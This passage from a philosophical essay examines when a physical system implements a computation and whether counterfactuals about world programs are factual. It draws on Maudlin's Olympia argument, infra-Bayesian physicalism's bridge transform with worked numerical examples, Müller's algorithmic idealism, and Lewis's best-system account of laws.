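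The natural reply is that the mapping must also cover what would have happened with other inputs. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that a device doesn't multiply just because we can match one of its runs with 3 × 3 = 9. It would also have to give the right answers to other inputs. The rock fails this test because we can't switch it between the two groups of temperatures the way the button switches the lamp.

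The philosopher David Chalmers defended a reply of this kind in the 1990s. Requiring counterfactuals isn't enough if we can define a state as any list of alternatives, because we can choose a list that matches the counterfactuals too. Chalmers therefore also required the state of a computation to have several components, each corresponding to its own part of the physical system. The parts must affect one another as the components do.

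Even a complete table of responses may fit two computations. Campero and colleagues describe an electronic device whose output is 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts represents 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 0 volts represents 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. So the same device computes AND or OR, depending on how we label its voltages.

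The theorem described earlier about neural networks and unrestricted mappings strengthens Putnam's argument because it applies even to mappings that preserve the results of interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that Sutter and colleagues, who proved the theorem in 2025, found such mappings very hard to construct in practice.

The same paper has a small example of how such a mapping works. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One circuit computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair matches, then compares them. A second circuit computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer, which it works out from all four objects at once. D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so we can define B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂", even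 though nothing in the second circuit directly records B₂.

An experimenter can set B₁ to 1 in the circuit with B₁ and B₂ by changing one value. To make the matching change in the circuit with D₁ and D₂, the experimenter must set D₁ to 1 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that uses only the second pair. If we count these two changes as a single intervention, the circuit with D₁ and D₂ implements the other circuit's algorithm.

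The paper accepts such mappings as a minimal standard for implementation because they give an experimenter full control over the algorithm's variables, but it adds that they may explain very little. A mapping that relies on parts the system itself uses is more useful, since it can help predict how the system will handle new inputs. In one trained network, researchers found the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ just by rotating the space of the network's internal values.

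This standard may suit a scientist who wants to make predictions, but it doesn't settle whether a reasoner is in LIVE or REPLAY. Under a very permissive rule for matching states, the reasoner would be in far too many worlds. If a stricter rule depends on what someone wants to explain, then whether the reasoner is in a given world depends on that too.

### Adding counterfactuals with idle machinery

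The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a different problem in 1989. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish, 2018) introduces it with two programs that, like BOTH and EITHER, go through the same states but perform different computations. The two programs must produce the same conscious experience if experience depends only on physical activity, but they might not if it depends on the computation.

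Maudlin imagines two machines. Klara carries out a computation that is supposed to produce conscious experience. Olympia goes through the same states by reading them from a recording, as REPLAY does. Olympia seems too simple to be conscious. Someone who thinks that running a computation requires the right counterfactuals can explain this by pointing out that if one of Olympia's states had been different, its later states would still have followed the recording.

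Maudlin then attaches a copy of Klara to every step of the recording. Each copy waits at the corresponding point in the calculation, ready to take over if Olympia's state ever differs from the recording. Olympia now has Klara's counterfactuals. But its state never does differ, so the copies never do anything. The same addition to REPLAY gives these results:

| Program | Signal and hand at step 5 | Hand if someone turns the signal green |
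|---|---|---|
| LIVE | red, left | right |
| REPLAY | red, left | left |
| REPLAY with idle copies | red, left | right |

Disconnecting the copies removes the counterfactuals without changing anything that happens. So if consciousness requires the counterfactuals, connecting or disconnecting these idle machines can turn consciousness on or off.

The switch could change what Olympia computes without any contradiction. Whether a glass is fragile depends on what would happen if someone dropped it, and what Olympia computes could also depend on what would happen in other circumstances. But experience seems to depend on what actually happens. Campero and colleagues cite the philosopher Colin Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. Integrated information theory, by contrast,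 bases consciousness on a system's causal structure and counts inactive parts as well as active ones.

Klein also objects that Olympia is a kind of oracle machine, which gets answers from an outside source instead of computing them, and so may not be the sort of computation that could produce experience. Standish considers another reply, based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If every possible outcome occurs in some branch, the copies of Klara do take over in some branches. This reply doesn't apply to REPLAY, because REPLAY is a deterministic program with only one history.

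In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) try to keep the counterfactuals but exclude the idle copies. They require any part that carries a counterfactual to also help produce the current state on the actual run.

They illustrate their approach with a machine that has two bits, x and y, and receives an input bit u. At each step the new x is the old y, and the new y is 1 if the old x and u differ and 0 if they are the same. The machine prints x. If x and y start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, it prints 0, 0, 1, 0. Four devices could produce this output:

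- A recurrent machine stores x and y in two registers and rewrites them at every step.
- An unfolded circuit has separate components for x and y at each step, up to a fixed number of steps.
- A lookup table stores the right output for every series of inputs.
- A trace player stores the output for this series only.

If the first input had been 0, the correct output would have been 0, 0, 0, 0. The trace player would still print 0, 0, 1, 0, but the other three devices would print the correct output. Those three differ in how someone could hold y at 0 throughout the run. This would mean holding one register in the recurrent machine and a different component at each step in the unfolded circuit, while an ordinary lookup table has no component for y. Only the recurrent machine has the internal structure that Kanai and Ma want to preserve. Its register for y is also in use at every step, unlike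 Olympia's idle copies, which could be removed without changing the run.

By this standard, LIVE contains the reasoner and neither version of REPLAY does. But ordinary machines have idle parts too. Suppose LIVE uses one circuit to raise the left hand on red and another to raise the right hand on green, and the signal stays red throughout a run. Removing the right-hand circuit would leave that run unchanged, just as removing the copies of Klara would leave Olympia's run unchanged. If idle parts never count, LIVE doesn't count as able to respond to green. If some do count, Kanai and Ma need a reason to exclude the copies. They exclude them partly by requiring interventions to have systematic effects, but interventions on Olympia do have systematic effects as long as the copies are connected.

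### A joint belief about programs and physics

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy and Appel ask whether the physical world depends on the output of the reasoner's program, rather than looking for physical states that match the program's states.

Each of their hypotheses is a joint belief about the outputs of programs and the physical state. The set Γ contains every possible way to assign outputs to programs. For two programs that each output one bit, Γ has four members. Mathematics determines which member is correct, but the reasoner can't run every program to find out. The set Φ contains the possible physical states, which may be whole histories of a universe. Each hypothesis can use its own Φ.

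Kosoy explained to Filan how a program's output is connected to the number that appears on the screen of a computer running it. Before the program finishes, the person running it doesn't know either one, but does know that they will be the same. The theory assigns outputs even to programs that never finish, which does no harm because no observation could contradict them.

A hypothesis also covers outputs that mathematics rules out. If a program's output is 0, the hypothesis still includes a belief about what the physical world would be like if the output were 1. A Solomonoff world program computes a history, but doesn't specify what that history would be if some calculation had a different answer.

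These counterfactuals differ from the ones that separate COPY and TWO-SOURCE. If g(3) were 0 instead of 1, X and Y would both be 0 in either program. The two programs therefore agree on counterfactuals about the output of g, and differ only if someone changes X and leaves g alone.

Kosoy and Appel use Knightian uncertainty for the unknown outputs, representing a belief as a set of probability distributions instead of giving each output a probability. The reasoner judges a plan by its worst expected result across the set. To consider what would follow if a program's output were 0, it keeps only the distributions in which the output is certain to be 0. If the belief had already fixed the output at 1, no such distribution would remain. Kosoy's example is whether the universe is running 2 + 2. Since we already know the answer, it always counts as running under the theory.

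### The bridge transform

The theory uses an operation called the bridge transform to work out which programs a world runs. The reasoner can then find itself in a world by checking whether that world runs the reasoner's own program, so the transform takes the place of a bridge hypothesis.

The transform adds a set α to each pair of an output assignment and a physical state. This set contains every output assignment that the physical world leaves open. Suppose there is only one program, with output 0 or 1. If α is {0}, the physical world determines that the output is 0, so it runs the program. If α is {0, 1}, the physical world leaves the output open, so it doesn't run the program.

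Let Θ be a hypothesis, and let θ distribute weight over triples (y, α, x), where y is an assignment of outputs and x is a physical state. The transformed hypothesis, Br(Θ), contains θ if it meets two conditions:

1. y ∈ α in every triple that has any weight.
2. pr(χ((s × id)θ)) ∈ Θ for every function s from Γ to Γ.

The first condition requires the outputs in each triple to be among those that α leaves open. The second is a three-step test. First, s changes the outputs from y to s(y), while id leaves α and x unchanged. Next, χ deletes every triple whose new outputs aren't in α. Finally, pr drops α from the remaining triples, and the result must belong to the original hypothesis Θ. We must therefore be able to switch to any output that a world leaves open without changing the physical state or violating the hypothesis. Because χ may delete some triples, Θ also contains distributions whose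 weights add up to less than 1.

For a single program with output 0 or 1, Kosoy and Appel prove a simple formula. Let P₀ be the probabilities of the physical states if the output is 0, and P₁ their probabilities if it is 1. The total variation distance d(P₀, P₁) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any set of states. Then:

highest probability that the world doesn't run the program = 1 − d(P₀, P₁)

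For example, suppose the physical state is either a or b, and the probability of a is 0.8 if the output is 0 and 0.3 if the output is 1. The distance between the two distributions is 0.5, so the probability that the world doesn't run the program is at most 0.5. This limit is the overlap between the distributions, which share 0.3 on a and 0.2 on b. A weight of 0.4 on "output 0, state a, program not run" would violate the second condition, because switching the output to 1 would put a weight of 0.4 on state a, which has a probability of only 0.3 under the hypothesis when the output is 1.

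The formula gives only an upper limit. The transform can establish that a world runs a program, but not that it doesn't, because a more detailed description of the world may always reveal a further difference. For example, state a might turn out to be two states, a₁ and a₂, one for each output.

### One program and two hypotheses

The next two hypotheses agree about everything that actually happens. In DEPENDS, the physical state is a if the program outputs 0 and b if it outputs 1. In FIXED, the physical state is a either way.

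| Hypothesis | State if output is 0 | State if output is 1 | Distance | Highest probability that the world doesn't run the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPENDS | a | b | 1 | 0 |
| FIXED | a | a | 0 | 1 |

The second condition of the bridge transform confirms the last column. In the triple (0, {0, 1}, a), the output is 0 but the world is compatible with either output. FIXED allows the output to switch to 1 while the state stays a, but DEPENDS doesn't, because it pairs output 1 with state b. The only triple with output 0 that DEPENDS allows is (0, {0}, a), in which the world runs the program.

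Suppose the output is 0. Mathematics fixes the output, so it will never be 1. Both hypotheses therefore give state a, and the reasoner observes a.

Unlike a Solomonoff reasoner, Kosoy and Appel's reasoner doesn't now update the weights of its hypotheses. It chooses a policy in advance, which specifies a response to every possible observation, and judges the policy by its total loss:

total loss = w₁ × (worst loss under DEPENDS) + w₂ × (worst loss under FIXED)

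Here w₁ and w₂ are the prior weights of the hypotheses. They never change, but an observation determines which hypotheses affect the response to it. Under a third hypothesis that gives state b whatever the output is, the reasoner would never see a, so its response to a would not affect the loss. But DEPENDS and FIXED both imply that the reasoner sees a when the output is 0, so both affect the response to a, with their prior weights.

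For example, suppose the reasoner wants the world to run the program, and its loss is 8 if the world doesn't. When it sees a, it can do nothing or run the program itself at a loss of 3. Doing nothing has a loss of 0 under DEPENDS and a worst-case loss of 8 under FIXED. Running the program has a worst-case loss of 3 under both.

| Weight of DEPENDS | Weight of FIXED | Total loss if it does nothing | Total loss if it pays |
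|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 3 |

The reasoner should do nothing if the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, but pay if they are equal. The observation is the same in both cases, so the prior determines what to do.

Kosoy told Filan that the prior should favour simple hypotheses and that a version of Solomonoff's construction could supply such a prior. The prior would then again depend on the choice of universal machine. A hypothesis like FIXED could compute what it would otherwise have to store, as COMPUTED-REPLAY does, so changing the machine could reverse whether the prior favours it over a hypothesis like DEPENDS.

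An ordinary Bayesian reasoner would do no better. If it gave each output a probability of 1/2, seeing a would double the odds in favour of FIXED, which predicted a with certainty. Learning that the output was 0 would then halve those odds, returning them to their original value, because under DEPENDS state a implies output 0.

Learning the output also changes the example. If we add "the output is 0" to FIXED, the physical world is no longer compatible with output 1, so the transform counts the program as running. Kosoy and Appel suggest that this may be right because the reasoner is part of the physical world, so once it knows the output, the world contains a record of it. Once the reasoner has added the output to both FIXED and DEPENDS, they therefore no longer differ on whether the world runs the program.

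### Why ordinary probabilities are not enough

Kosoy has said that for ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the transform counts more or less every program as always running. A version of FIXED shows why. Suppose it gives each output a probability of exactly 1/2, and the state is a whatever the output. Suppose also that the world doesn't run the program in the half of the cases where the output is 0. The second condition then requires the hypothesis to allow switching those cases to output 1. But the other half already have output 1, so the switch would give output 1 a probability of 1, and the hypothesis allows only 1/2. The world must therefore run the program, even though the physical state doesn't depend on the output.

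With Knightian uncertainty, FIXED also contains a distribution that assigns probability 1 to output 1, so the switch is allowable and the world can leave the output open.

Averaging hypotheses before applying the transform can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the physical state equals the output in one hypothesis and its opposite in another. Each hypothesis implies that the world runs the program. If we average them with equal weight, each physical state becomes equally likely whatever the output is, and the transform no longer implies that the world runs the program. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by transforming each hypothesis separately and then averaging the results. Whether a program counts as running can therefore depend on how the reasoner divides its beliefs into hypotheses.

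### When the program is the reasoner

The reasoner can apply the same test to its own program. In Kosoy's example, a reasoner may find itself in a red room and has to decide which hand to raise. The program is the reasoner, its input is the sight of the red room, and its output is "left" or "right". The hypothesis predicts that the reasoner will see a red room if the physical world would be different for each output. It doesn't predict this if the world would be the same either way, even if the world contains a red room and a body with its left hand raised.

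LIVE naturally corresponds to DEPENDS, and REPLAY, with a record that doesn't depend on the reasoner's program, corresponds to FIXED. Suppose the loss is 2 if the reasoner raises its left hand, 6 if it raises its right hand, and 10 if the world doesn't run its program. Let the prior weight be 1/10 for LIVE and 9/10 for REPLAY.

| Choice | Loss from LIVE | Loss from REPLAY | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
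| Left | 0.2 | 9 | 9.2 |
| Right | 0.6 | 9 | 9.6 |

REPLAY adds the same amount to both totals, so the reasoner should choose left as long as LIVE has any nonzero weight, however small. The reasoner's observations haven't refuted REPLAY, but it acts on LIVE because its choice makes no difference in REPLAY. The size of the prior did matter when the reasoner was deciding whether to pay for another program to run.

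The theory also implies that adding the copies doesn't make Olympia run Klara's program on the input the program actually receives. If the program had a different output for that input and the recording stayed the same, Olympia's state would still match the recording, so the copies would stay idle and nothing physical would change. The unused circuit in LIVE isn't a problem for the theory, because it considers each input separately. If the signal is always red, LIVE runs the reasoner's program on red and not on green.

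The answer changes if someone made the recording by filming Klara. If Klara's program had a different output, the recording would be different too, so a world that contains both Klara and the recording runs the program. The question of whether the replay is a second run makes no sense in this theory. Kosoy told Filan that "either I exist or I don't exist", and that the number of copies isn't well defined, because there is no clear point at which thickening a computer's wires, or having it compute every byte twice to catch errors, turns it into two computers.

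### Showing that a world does not run a program

The original bridge transform can't rule out that a world runs a program, and this restricts which preferences a reasoner can have. Suppose the reasoner prefers the program not to run, so its loss is 8 if the world runs it and 0 otherwise. Under DEPENDS, the loss is 8. Under FIXED, the transform can't rule out that the world runs the program, so the worst-case loss is also 8. The reasoner therefore can't treat FIXED as the better world.

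Under this restriction, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, running more programs can never make things worse. This implies that death is the worst possible outcome for a reasoner that cares only about its own experiences. They find this odd because people can imagine worlds worse than nothing.

A revised version of the theory, published in 2025 with mathematics by Kosoy, removes the restriction. Its conservative bridge transform starts from the results of the original transform and keeps those in which the physical world leaves the most outputs open. It then adds any others needed for consistency. Under FIXED, it keeps the triple (0, {0, 1}, a) and drops (0, {0}, a), so FIXED now implies that the world doesn't run the program. The loss falls from 8 to 0 under FIXED and stays at 8 under DEPENDS.

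The conservative transform lacks a useful property of the original, that making a hypothesis more specific can only remove possibilities. Under the conservative transform, it can also bring back possibilities that were ruled out. For example, FIXED rules out that the world runs the program, but FIXED combined with the fact that the output is 0 implies that the world does run it.

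## Whether there is a fact for the reasoner to get right

A reasoner may have practical reasons to care about a difference it can't detect. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, for example, it can want the world to run a certain program. But caring about the difference doesn't make either possibility true. If a reasoner gives COPY a probability of 8/9, could anything about the world make this belief correct or mistaken?

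Philosophers of science face a similar question when two theories fit all the same evidence. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, distinguish four responses. We can suspend judgement, accept one theory on faith, look for other grounds such as simplicity, or deny that there are two theories at all. A Solomonoff reasoner takes the third option by favouring simplicity, but this can lead it to the true program only if COPY and TWO-SOURCE really are rivals.

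### One theory written twice

A theory in French and its German translation are clearly the same theory, so nobody needs evidence to choose between them. Frost-Arnold and Magnus find a less obvious case in Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity. When a magnet and a conductor move relative to each other, a current flows in the conductor. Physicists had explained this by an electric field if the magnet was moving, and by a force arising in the conductor if the conductor was moving. The current was the same either way, and Einstein concluded that these were two descriptions of one situation. Galileo had been more cautious about a similar case, holding that people below deck can't tell whether their ship is moving but that there is still a fact about whether it is.

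Einstein had to give up absolute motion to make the two descriptions agree. To merge COPY and TWO-SOURCE, we would have to give up the claim about where Y gets its value, but we could still say that X and Y both equal g(t) at every step.

Frost-Arnold and Magnus discuss an argument from the philosopher John Norton that supports such mergers. On this argument, if we can easily prove that two theories have the same observable consequences, their structures must be very similar. Anything that appears in only one of them isn't needed to derive the observations, so it may not represent anything physical. The proof for COPY and TWO-SOURCE takes one line: X always equals g(t), so copying X gives the same result as computing g(t) again. In RELAY, the unneeded part is the hidden variable W.

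This can't be a general rule, because scientists sometimes learn to detect what they once couldn't. Physicists would have been rash to drop neutrinos just before the first neutrino detectors were built. Frost-Arnold and Magnus therefore advise against merging two theories if later observations may distinguish them, or if the disputed part helps scientists develop the theory. No later observation can distinguish COPY from TWO-SOURCE. But a reasoner who thinks that Y copies X may look for a connection between X and Y, and could discover something useful even if neither program is quite right.

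Merging COPY and TWO-SOURCE also has a drawback that merging the French and German versions of a theory doesn't. The French and German versions imply the same answer to every question, but COPY and TWO-SOURCE imply opposite answers about what the program would have printed if X had been 0, so anyone who merges them has to say that this question has no answer.

### Starting from the reasoner's own state

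Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, proposes a theory in which no world program is fundamental. It starts from self states, abstract patterns that describe an agent at a single moment. Each self state has objective chances of leading to various others, and a universal method of induction determines these chances. In the simplest version, called the bit model, a self state is a finite string of bits, the next state adds one more bit, and Solomonoff induction gives the chances. After n ones in a row, the chance of a 0 is usually of the order of 1/n. The exact value depends on the choice of universal machine, so it isn't one of the theory's predictions.

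COPY and TWO-SOURCE contribute to the chances in the same way, so the theory doesn't require a choice between them. Müller similarly holds that an agent with many identical copies is the pattern they all share, so it makes no sense for the agent to ask which copy it is. If we extend this view to world programs, an agent whose self state is contained in two programs isn't in one rather than the other.

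The main argument for starting here is that "What will I see next?" may have an answer even when the facts about the world don't provide one. Müller imagines a dying patient who has arranged for a company to scan her brain and simulate her on a computer. She could have a complete description of the scan and the simulation and still not know whether to expect to wake up in the simulation. The theory also recovers much of the ordinary picture of the world. Müller proves in *Law without law* (2019) that it will seem to agents in the bit model as if they live in an external world with simple, probabilistic laws.

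The tradeoff is that the external world becomes an approximate description, and nothing guarantees that different agents share one. The bit model also rules out forgetting, because every self state begins with all the earlier ones. Müller considers this unrealistic and is working on a better version. Sienicki, in the 2026 revision of *Algorithmic Idealism I*, stresses that the theory's strongest results apply only to the bit model, and that nobody has fully extended them to models with forgetting.

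The theory also eliminates most counterfactual facts. It gives the chances of what the agent will see next from every self state, including those the agent isn't in, so the agent can ask what it would probably have seen if its own state had been different. But X isn't part of its self state, so to ask what would have followed from flipping X, the agent has to use an approximate description of an external world. COPY and TWO-SOURCE are equally accurate descriptions.

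### The best summary of what happens

The philosopher David Lewis started instead from everything that actually happens in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* explains that, on his view, reality is nothing more than an arrangement of local properties in space and time. Laws, causes and counterfactuals all hold because of this arrangement.

Lewis's best-system account explains how an arrangement of facts can produce laws. The best system is the true summary of the world's history that best balances simplicity and strength, meaning the amount of information it gives. These can conflict, since adding information can make a summary very long. If the system includes probabilities, they should also fit what happens. According to PhilPapers' *Best-Systems Analyses*, a generalization is a law if it is an axiom or a theorem of this system.

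For the row of bits that LAW prints, "every bit is 0 or 1" is a simple but weak summary, and a list of all the bits is strong but long. LAW's rule and the 20 starting bits together make the best summary, because they are both short and complete. The rule is a law of that world because it belongs to this summary, and COMPUTED-REPLAY is only a longer summary of the same history. Simplicity therefore matters to counterfactuals because it helps determine what the laws are, not because it helps the reasoner guess at a hidden mechanism.

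The account has more trouble with COPY and TWO-SOURCE. COPY's rules are X = g(t) and Y = X, while TWO-SOURCE's are X = g(t) and Y = g(t). As statements about the history, each pair implies the other, so all three equations are laws whichever pair we start from. If we suppose that X was 0 at step 3, we have to break some of them:

| Value of Y at step 3 | Laws broken | COPY's axioms broken | TWO-SOURCE's axioms broken |
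|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X = g(t), Y = g(t) | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | X = g(t), Y = X | 2 | 1 |

Counting broken laws gives a tie, while the result of counting only broken axioms depends on which pair of axioms we choose. We could choose the shorter pair, but which pair is shorter depends on the language we write them in, just as the length of a program depends on the universal machine.

A change of language can be small. Let E be 1 when X and Y are equal, and 0 when they differ. Someone who treats X and E as the basic variables can summarize the whole history as X = g(t) and E = 1. If X had been 0 and E had still been 1, Y would have been 0, as in COPY. In a more extreme case described by Lewis, we invent a word, F, that applies to things only in a world exactly like ours. The very short sentence "everything is F" would then imply every truth about the world, so every truth would be a law.

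Lewis replied that only some properties are natural, and that the competing summaries may mention only these. Having a certain electric charge might be a natural property, but being F is not. Philosophers still disagree about whether the account needs this restriction. Sider (2025), in *Accept No Substitutes*, defends it. Urbaniak and Leuridan, in *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood*, argue that the problem is less dangerous than Lewis thought and doesn't require natural properties. Wheeler (2016), in *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws*, would also like to avoid natural properties but finds problems with recent attempts to do so.

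Allowing only natural properties would rule out F and perhaps E. But a reasoner who didn't already know whether Y or E was natural couldn't find out by observation, since we can translate any record of X and Y into a record of X and E. And if X and Y are both natural, we still have to choose between the axioms Y = X and Y = g(t).

Lewis also worried that standards of simplicity might come from us, a concern that *The Relativity of Best Systems* takes up. He hoped that one system would win by any reasonable standard. That would happen if the choice were between LAW and a 10,000-bit recording, but not if it were between COPY and TWO-SOURCE.

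Meyer (2025), in *Best Systems in Lawless Worlds*, objects that Lewis's account attributes laws even to worlds that have none. Suppose a separate coin toss determined each bit in a row, and the row followed LAW's rule by coincidence. The best system would still contain that rule. Someone who thinks that flipping one bit would have left the others unchanged must believe that counterfactuals depend on more than what actually happens.

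### A mechanism that no one inside can reach

Suppose COPY runs on a computer in an office, and a reasoner lives inside the simulated world. A programmer could pause the computer at step 3, flip X and watch it print a 0. Even if the programmer never does this, it is true that flipping X would change the printed bit. A reasoner who believed in TWO-SOURCE would therefore be wrong, although nothing it could observe would reveal the mistake.

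This is a good reason to think there can be facts about mechanisms that no one in a world can discover. But in this example, the computer's circuits make the counterfactual true. If our own world doesn't run on anything, there are no such circuits, and we would have to say that Y's dependence on X is a basic feature of the world, in addition to all the values that X and Y ever have.

Physics has some examples of facts that may be out of reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes the philosopher John Earman's point that general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that no observer could tell apart, even one who lived forever. Most people would probably accept that such a universe has one shape or the other. These universes differ in what exists, even if the difference is too far away for the observer to see. So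 do BUTTON-COPY and RELAY, because only RELAY contains W. COPY and TWO-SOURCE, however, contain the same variables with the same values, so someone could accept Earman's example and still deny that there is a fact about which of these two programs is true.

A closer comparison is Newton's physics, which makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed in some direction. The philosopher Kyle Stanford recommends dropping any claim about this speed, since the theory itself implies that we can't have evidence for one. He also points out that choosing the wrong version would leave most of our beliefs true. Similarly, a reasoner who accepts COPY in a world that runs TWO-SOURCE would be right about every value of X and Y, and wrong only about what would have happened after certain changes.

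If the mechanism is real, then the probability of 8/9 for COPY is a degree of belief about a fact, although no one inside the world can ever check it. The reasoner would also need a reason, beyond the existence of that fact, to think that shorter programs are more likely to be true when their predictions are identical.

### Can evidence reach it after all?

In 1991 the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin raised two objections to the idea that evidence often can't decide between theories. One is that what we can observe changes. Scientists invent new instruments and discover new connections between hidden things and visible ones, so two theories that make the same predictions today may make different ones in a century.

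This is good advice for a reasoner who suspects that a hidden wire carries W, since it may one day find the wire. But it doesn't help with two complete world programs, which already include every instrument anyone in the world will ever build and all its readings. As the Encyclopedia explains, defenders of underdetermination often make the same reply, comparing whole systems of the world instead of single theories. Laudan and Leplin's point still matters in practice, because a reasoner can't be sure that a state is unreachable just because nobody has reached it yet.

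Their other objection is that evidence can support a theory indirectly. If a more general theory implies one of two observationally equivalent theories but not the other, evidence for the general theory also supports the one it implies.

Suppose a world has 101 pairs of clocks. In each pair, either the first clock drives the second through a cable or both follow a radio signal. The reasoner can stop the first clock in 100 of the pairs, and each time the second clock stops too. It can see the last pair but can never affect it. That pair would look the same with a cable or a radio signal, but the other pairs make a cable seem much more likely.

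A Solomonoff reasoner can agree. Making an exception for the last pair might add 17 bits to the program in which every pair has a cable, about 7 to pick out that pair and perhaps 10 to describe the exception. The odds are then 131,072 to 1 in favour of the shorter program. The trials haven't changed these odds, because both programs predicted every result. But the trials did rule out a program in which every pair used radio, which might have been just as probable beforehand as the one in which every pair had a cable. This made a cable in the last pair more probable.

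Indirect evidence can therefore help the reasoner learn about one part of a world from other parts. It can't change the odds between complete programs that make the same predictions, and a different universal machine could reverse a 17-bit margin. It also doesn't favor cables over a version of RELAY in which every pair of clocks has its own hidden W. In that version, stopping the first clock would first change W, which would then stop both clocks. All 100 trials would have the same results as with cables, and no other part of the world could provide evidence about W.

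Many philosophers would refuse to take this rival seriously, because a recipe can produce something like it for any theory. André Kukla proposed several such recipes. In one, the world obeys a theory only while someone is observing it. Stanford replies that rivals like this are no more troubling for science than Descartes' deceiving demon is for our beliefs in general. A Solomonoff reasoner can't dismiss RELAY so easily, since it gives every program some weight and RELAY is only a few bits longer than BUTTON-COPY.

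### Counterfactuals as answers to a modeller's questions

Perhaps we should ask what counterfactuals are for. The sealed power supply described earlier, connected to a 1,000-ohm resistor, held either the voltage or the current fixed. An engineer will say that whichever one it fixes causes the other. The resistor is the same either way, so its own physics can't determine which is the cause. We have to include the supply and consider what would happen if we changed something:

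| Change | Supply that fixes the voltage | Supply that fixes the current |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 volt, 1 milliamp | 1 volt, 1 milliamp |
| Double the setting on the supply | 2 volts, 2 milliamps | 2 volts, 2 milliamps |
| Replace the resistor with a 2,000-ohm one | 1 volt, 0.5 milliamps | 2 volts, 1 milliamp |

The results are physical facts that anyone can check. The modeller decides which changes matter. Someone who only turned the knob could use either causal model, but someone who replaced resistors would need the right one.

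Some sets of questions are also more natural than others, because a little information answers all of them. An engineer who knows the setting of the supply and the resistance of each component can answer a huge number of questions about voltages and currents. Someone who wanted to know a few voltages, the weights of a few components and the remainder when the number of protons in a wire is divided by three would need completely different information for each kind of question. The model in which voltage causes current suits a fixed-voltage supply because one number, 1 volt, applies whatever resistor we use, while the opposite model would need a new current for each resistor.

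This approach explains why counterfactuals seem to depend both on the world and on us. It is useful for the programmer in the office to ask what would happen if X were flipped, and COPY gives the right answer. The reasoner inside can't test any question whose answer depends on the choice between COPY and TWO-SOURCE, so it may use whichever is more convenient. But we need a way to measure how much information a set of questions requires, and this again depends on the language. A modeller also has to judge which questions would be useful in situations that may never arise, and that judgement is itself counterfactual.

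### Using counterfactuals to justify counterfactuals

Leong (2022), in *$1000 USD prize*, argues that this circle is unavoidable. Leong finds it absurd to suppose, as Lewis did, that other possible worlds are as real as ours, and concludes that counterfactuals must be at least partly a human construction. If they are an essential part of how people make sense of the world, we can study them only by using them and describing what we find. If people instead adopted them because they are useful, we would justify that choice by imagining people thinking in various ways and then imagining how well each way would work in various circumstances, and both steps use counterfactuals.

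Leong considers the objection that we might need counterfactuals to justify using them, but not to understand what they mean. Leong replies that someone without the concept could manipulate the right symbols but wouldn't understand what they were doing, and that even their instructions would have to take the form "if you are given string s, do y". The last point is not convincing. A vending machine can follow the rule "if a coin arrives, release a drink" by responding to the coins that do arrive, and this doesn't require any view about what would have happened if a different coin had arrived.

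If Leong is right, the circle still doesn't show which counterfactuals to accept. A reasoner that uses COPY and one that uses TWO-SOURCE could each imagine other ways of thinking and conclude that its own works well.

TailCalled (2022), in *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, suggests a way out of the circle. On this view, people made up counterfactuals, but causality is real, and evolution responds to it directly. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and some survive better than others, so selection doesn't require a counterfactual about how one organism would have fared with different DNA. If survival depends on bringing about certain results, this process favours organisms that reason about causes.

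Evolution could explain why reasoners have counterfactuals that work, without using counterfactuals to justify them. But it can only select for differences that affect survival. An organism that assumed its world ran BUTTON-COPY would press the same buttons as one that assumed RELAY, and both would survive equally well.
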